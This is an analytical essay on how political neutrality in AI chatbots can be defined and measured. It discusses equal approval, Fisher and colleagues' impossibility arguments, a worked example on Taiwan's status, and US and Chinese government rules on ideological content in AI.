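A model is neutral under Anthropic's test if it helps equally well with matching requests from opposite sides. An essay may be as one-sided as the user wants, as long as the model writes an equally good one for the other side.

Other definitions apply to a single answer. One requires equal space for each side's case. OpenAI uses a looser version, which counts an answer as biased if it neglects one of several "legitimate viewpoints" without being asked to. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes equal approval, meaning that people on each side should be equally likely to call the answer fair to their view. A third definition requires the answer to be accurate, whichever side the facts favour. Refusal could also count as neutral, since a model that declines to discuss a dispute writes nothing in favour of anyone.

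Some researchers take the neutral point from a population. The survey by Westwood and colleagues used the middle of American opinion, and Chupilkin's United Nations study set zero at the average position of the member states. A last definition doesn't require any one model to be neutral, as long as users can choose among models with different stances.

### Why full neutrality may be impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues, in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give several reasons why no system can achieve it:

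- Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some political views reject.
- The political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political positions too.
- Taking no position tends to help the stronger side.
- Nobody can verify neutrality, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden.

They add the technical reason that training text and human raters have biases, and that a model that is neutral on average can still sometimes give a biased answer because it chooses words partly at random.

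These arguments are not equally strong. A model that always recommends the moderate policy does take a side, but it could describe several policies without recommending any. The technical argument shows that neutrality is hard to reach with current methods, not that it is impossible. The first argument is the hardest to answer, because a model that sets out both sides of a question treats it as open, and someone who thinks it is closed will see that as taking a side. The Chinese government, for example, considers the question of Taiwan closed. Fisher and colleagues accept that a limited kind of neutrality may be possible for people who already share values such as tolerance.

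They borrow the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and describe eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system, and one to all the systems people use. They rate each on utility (whether users get helpful information), safety, clarity, fairness to all viewpoints, and user agency (users' control over the information they get).

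| Level | Approximation | What happens | Criteria it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Utility, user agency |
| Answer | Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | Clarity, user agency |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Answer | Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels the answer as biased | Safety, fairness |
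| System | Uniform neutrality | The model responds consistently, whoever asks and whichever side the question concerns | User agency |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's politics | Safety, fairness |
| System | System transparency | The developer documents the system's biases | Safety, fairness |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different biases coexist | Safety, clarity |

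The researchers rate no approximation as both safe and respectful of user agency. Their ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the tension is real, because a model that gives users whatever political content they want will give some of them misleading content.

The approximations also conflict with one another. A model cannot both mirror each user's politics (reflective neutrality) and answer every user alike (uniform neutrality). Reflective neutrality would count as bias under OpenAI's standard, which allows a model to match a user's tone but not to let the user's slant affect its reasoning or coverage.

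Fisher and colleagues also tested which approximations models used. They first judged that questions about voting procedures and universal rights, for example, should get a direct answer, and that questions of political opinion should get several viewpoints. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints on 99 per cent of the opinion questions, while DeepSeek-R1 took a side on about 21 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cautious. On universal rights, it presented several viewpoints 69 per cent of the time and avoided the question 17 per cent of the time.

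All these models are now old, and GPT-4o did the labelling. Its labels matched those of human annotators only 75 per cent of the time on a small sample. The result for Claude also depends on the researchers' decision to treat the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as settled. Several governments dispute some of those rights, so a researcher could just as well have scored Claude's answers as balanced and the direct ones as biased.

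### Equal approval

Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, rejects two simpler ideas of neutrality. The first is that a chatbot should never change anyone's political views. In an experiment from early 2024, conversations with several models raised people's intention to vote for Joe Biden by up to two percentage points, although nobody had told the models to persuade. A developer could train a model until such shifts disappeared, but that model would work against any change in users' views, including one based on good evidence, and might withhold facts or lie to prevent it. Stray argues that whether the shift towards Biden was acceptable depends on how it happened.

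The other idea of neutrality is objectivity. An instruction to present the facts does not specify which facts to include, and an answer can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true.

Stray's alternative, maximum equal approval, adapts Wikipedia's policy on neutral articles. Researchers show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly represents their view alongside other views, not whether it is the answer they would prefer. Among answers that every side approves at the same rate, the best is the one with the highest rate.

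Suppose 80 per cent of one side and 25 per cent of the other approve of answer A, while 45 per cent of each side approve of answer B. Stray's rule selects B. Now add answer C, approved by 70 per cent of the first side and 60 per cent of the second. Strict equality still selects B, although C has higher approval on both sides. A rule that maximises the approval of the less satisfied side would select C, because that side's approval is 60 per cent for C and 45 per cent for B. This second rule is the more sensible reading, and it fits Stray's other description of the target as "the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously".

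The proposal rests on equal respect for the people who hold opposing views, so it does not imply that their arguments are equally good. It also gives a number researchers can check, but they first have to decide which groups count as sides. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups. Someone could exploit the first criterion by planting enough text online to make a fringe position look popular.

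Stray expects the winning answer to be accurate too, because people would not approve of an answer that left out their side's evidence. This holds only if people on each side care about accuracy. On very divisive questions, approval may be low whatever the answer. Stray suggests that the best answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might satisfy only 20 per cent of each side. That figure is a guess, since Stray generated three sample answers but did not survey anyone about them.

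### Two baselines for states

Choi and colleagues distinguish two baselines for research on states. A model can be faithful to each state's actual conduct, or it can treat all states identically. Their example is a prediction that people from developing countries have less education than people from developed ones. If the statistics confirm it, the prediction is unbiased by the first standard but biased by the second, because it departs from an ideal in which the groups are equal.

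The same thing can happen with a question about the Security Council. Suppose a user asks which permanent member is most likely to veto a draft resolution on Syria, and the model answers "Russia". This is faithful to the record, since Russia has vetoed more than a dozen drafts on Syria and France has vetoed none. But the answer treats Russia and France differently, so it fails the second baseline. The answer "any of the five could" treats all five members identically but hides a large difference in their voting records.

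Choi and colleagues prefer fidelity to a state's actual conduct over identical treatment. They argue that states differ in how selfishly they act, and that the moral case for equal treatment is weaker for states than for people. Fidelity makes sense for forecasts, where a model that ignored the record would be useless. Identical treatment is the better standard for assigning blame, because Russia's past vetoes do not show who was at fault in a new incident at sea. When researchers invent an incident, as Bladon and Bent did, there is also no actual conduct for the answer to match.

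Many real questions fall between the two. In Chupilkin's endorsement experiment, Russian-backed policies received lower ratings, which fails the test of identical treatment. Whether this is bias depends on how much of Russia's record is relevant to each policy, and we can't determine that from either baseline.

### Is Taiwan a country?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether Taiwan is a country. Taiwan has about 23 million people, an elected government, an army and a currency. The People's Republic of China has never governed Taiwan but claims it as part of its territory. The People's Republic has held China's seat at the United Nations since 1971. About a dozen states formally recognise the government in Taipei. Many others, including the United States, trade with Taiwan and keep unofficial offices there but do not recognise it as a state. Some of them do not accept Beijing's claim either.

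| Definition | What the answer would be | What someone has to choose first |
|---|---|---|
| Equal help with matching requests | Whatever the model would write about a comparable case | Which cases are comparable |
| Equal space | Each side's arguments at the same length | Whose positions count as sides |
| Equal approval | The text that people on every side are most willing to call fair | Whom to survey, and in which groups |
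| Accuracy | The facts about government and recognition, and the fact that the title is disputed | Which facts are relevant, and what "country" means |
| Refusal | No answer | Which questions are too contested to answer |
| Matching a public | The most common view, or the middle one | Which public |
| Matching the community of states | Probably "no", judging by recognition | Whether withholding recognition counts as a "no" |
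| A range of models | A different answer from each model | Which models people can use |

Equal space, equal approval and both kinds of matching require first choosing whose views count, and that choice can determine the result. If a writer divides the space equally between Beijing and supporters of an independent Taiwan, Beijing's case gets half. The writer could also include the view that the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, is already a sovereign state and has no need to declare independence, and the view that Taiwan's legal status is undetermined. Beijing's case would then get a quarter.

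Equal approval is also hard to measure, because people in mainland China may not feel free to tell a researcher that an answer treating Taiwan as a country is fair. Surveying only people in Taiwan would avoid this problem but exclude one of the main parties to the dispute.

Paired requests work well for essays, because a judge can compare a model's essay arguing that Taiwan is a country with its essay arguing that Taiwan is part of China. The direct question "Is Taiwan a country?" has no obvious counterpart. Kosovo and Somaliland both govern themselves, but about a hundred states recognise Kosovo and almost none recognise Somaliland. If a model answers "yes" for Kosovo and "it is disputed" for Taiwan, its answers are consistent if the criterion is recognition, but not if it is self-government.

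Defining neutrality as accuracy runs into the same difficulty, because international lawyers have two theories of statehood. Under one, a state exists if it has a population, a territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states, while under the other it also needs their recognition. The facts about Taiwan are fairly clear, but they do not determine which theory is right.

The definitions conflict most directly over facts that help one side. The People's Republic has never governed Taiwan, and this is relevant, so an accurate answer should probably include it. But if many people in China regard that fact as slanted, an answer that omits it could win more equal approval from the two sides. The two kinds of matching can also give different answers. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan, but a survey of Taiwan's public could well produce a "yes".

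One answer is reasonably neutral by several definitions. It would explain that Taiwan governs itself and functions as a country in most practical respects, that China claims it and few states recognise it, and that whether it counts as a country depends on whether a country needs recognition. This is accurate, covers the main positions, and would work in the same form for Kosovo and Somaliland. It might also get fairly high approval from several sides, though nobody can know without asking them.

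Stray cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar in which models gave different answers in Armenian and Azerbaijani about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. Stray thinks it is obvious that all users should get the same answer, but less obvious what that answer should be. The difference could be justified if neutrality means matching the views of a public and the relevant public is the people who speak the language. But a model that moves towards Beijing's position in Mandarin would then count as neutral in each language separately, which is a good reason to be wary of that standard.

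### False balance and the choice of a centre

False balance, or "both-sidesism", means presenting a weak claim as the equal of a well-supported one. Fisher and colleagues list it among the drawbacks of presenting all reasonable views. They also note that the quality of available information can differ between political sides, so a model that aims for balance may have to include misinformation.

It would be false balance to write that some people think Taipei governs Taiwan and others think Beijing does. A developer could avoid this by requiring accuracy on the factual part of a question and balance on the rest, but people also disagree about which part is factual. Fisher and colleagues give an example of a decision tree that sorts questions by how they should be answered. It can handle "Where can I vote?", but they acknowledge that it has trouble with the question of whether human activity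 causes climate change.

Stray is more willing to include weak claims when the user believes them. A model should present the flat-earth theory's best arguments to someone who holds it, and let them fail on their merits, but it need not mention the theory every time someone asks about the planet. This approach treats the user with respect, and it also means that users with different beliefs can get different answers to the same factual question, which uniform neutrality would not allow.

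The choice of topics can hide a bias. OpenAI took its topics from the platforms of the main American parties and from prominent cultural issues. Such a test measures departures from the range of American debate, so a view that both parties share is unlikely to register as biased. For example, if both parties regard an American alliance as good for the world, a model can repeat this without seeming to favour either, though a foreign reader might see it as a clear national stance.

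The centre of a scale has the same problem, including scales inside a model. A typical probe, the kind of classifier that Tam used to find a partisan direction in Llama, calculates a score from an activation *h*:

score = w·h + b

The direction *w* and the constant *b* both come from the training texts. In a logistic probe, a common type, a score of zero means the text is equally likely to come from either group. Suppose a researcher trains one probe on equal numbers of Republican and Democratic tweets, then another on the same number of Democratic tweets and twice as many Republican tweets of the same kind. The direction stays about the same, but *b* rises by ln 2, or about 0.69. A text that scored −0.3 now scores about +0.39, which puts it on the Republican side, although neither the text nor the language model has changed.

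Training on speeches from the German parliament would put the zero in yet another place. Steering a model to zero therefore makes its activations equally typical of two groups in one collection of texts. That can be a useful reference point, but it is no more neutral than the collection.

### What governments require

The American government's main text on the subject is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed in July of that year. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour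 of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The order combines two of the definitions above, accuracy and transparency, since a developer can comply with part of the second principle by disclosing its judgements. The ban on building in judgements covers only intentional ones, so it would not apply to a stance that a model picked up by accident from state media in its training text, though such a stance might still violate the requirement to be truthful.

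The order also takes a position on what counts as neutral. DEI is the only dogma it names, and its description of DEI includes incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Many social scientists study both, so the principle of neutrality could conflict with the principle of truth-seeking. However, some of the order's complaints do not depend on politics, such as the complaint that a model changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, which is a factual error.

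In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which restates the principle of neutrality without mentioning DEI. Agencies must ask sellers for the model's usage policy, technical documentation, user guides and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those with paired political prompts, and for comparisons across languages. The guidance sets no pass mark for these tests and doesn't define a balanced answer. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

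Agencies may also ask what training took place abroad and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. The answers would reveal changes made for Chinese regulators. But the requirements do not apply to models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence, which is how many people get Qwen and DeepSeek models. The guidance only advises agencies to check such models before use. Neither the guidance nor the order mentions models that favour the United States in disputes with other countries.

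Agencies have since moved in different directions. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, issued a clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately. The government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time.

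In *GSA's New AI Clause*, the law firm Baker Botts objected that an earlier draft of the clause gave no standard for what counts as ideological content and allowed the government to use undisclosed tests. Officials could regard a company's check for racial bias in its model as ideological. The final clause removes the ban but keeps the testing, so the objection about the standard still matters.

The Pentagon kept the original principles. Its memo of 20 October 2026 describes compliance as mandatory and supplies template contract language, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Within two days, one agency's weaker clause took effect and the Pentagon reaffirmed the stronger wording, so a company selling the same model to both has to satisfy two versions of neutrality.

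Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires services to "adhere to the core socialist values" rather than to be neutral. These values are an official list of 12, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The article also forbids services to incite subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system. The measures exempt developers who do not serve the public in China, so a Chinese company could in principle offer a different model abroad.

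More detailed requirements cover the answers themselves. National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the 2024 technical document, names more than 30 risks and includes guidance on answering questions about China's political system and history. A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), then took effect on 1 November 2025. The Georgetown research centre CSET published a translation with a summary, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in which it doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

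The two systems differ in scope as well as content. The American rules cover what the government buys, and the order states that the federal government should be hesitant to regulate models on the private market. The Chinese rules cover every service open to the public. The answer about Taiwan sketched above, in which the island's status depends on one's theory of statehood, would fit the American principle of acknowledging uncertainty. Because that answer treats the island's status as an open question, a public chatbot in China could hardly give it.

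### Whether to aim at neutrality

The best argument for trying to make a widely used chatbot neutral is that it will answer political questions whether or not its developer has thought about them. Stray points out that no company can work out the right moral position on every dispute in every country, so the default has to be reasonable for questions that nobody foresaw. If conversations with models can change how people intend to vote, a developer that lets its model take sides gains influence over elections in places it knows little about. Fisher and colleagues add that people can reasonably disagree about values and that users should be able to make up their own minds. By these arguments, a model that leans less is an improvement even if it is never perfectly neutral.

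Opponents of neutrality can accept all of that and still object to calling an answer neutral. Somebody has to choose the sides, the comparable cases or the relevant facts, and a user who is told that an answer is neutral has no reason to ask who chose. Readers of a newspaper with open political loyalties can at least allow for them. An answer that gives an invader and its victim the same sympathy also helps the invader, and Stray acknowledges that equal treatment can be unjust when one party is much stronger than the other.

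Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would describe a model's leanings on several dimensions and their possible sources, with separate versions for different countries and languages. The label would make the choices visible, but it would not be enough on its own, because they also cite evidence that biased models influence people's political decisions even when people know about the bias.

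The objection therefore applies more to claiming neutrality than to pursuing it. A developer can try to write answers that more sides accept as fair, and publish which sides it consulted and which facts it treated as settled. For the question about Taiwan, users could then see whether the developer had consulted people in Taipei or Beijing, or only people in San Francisco.
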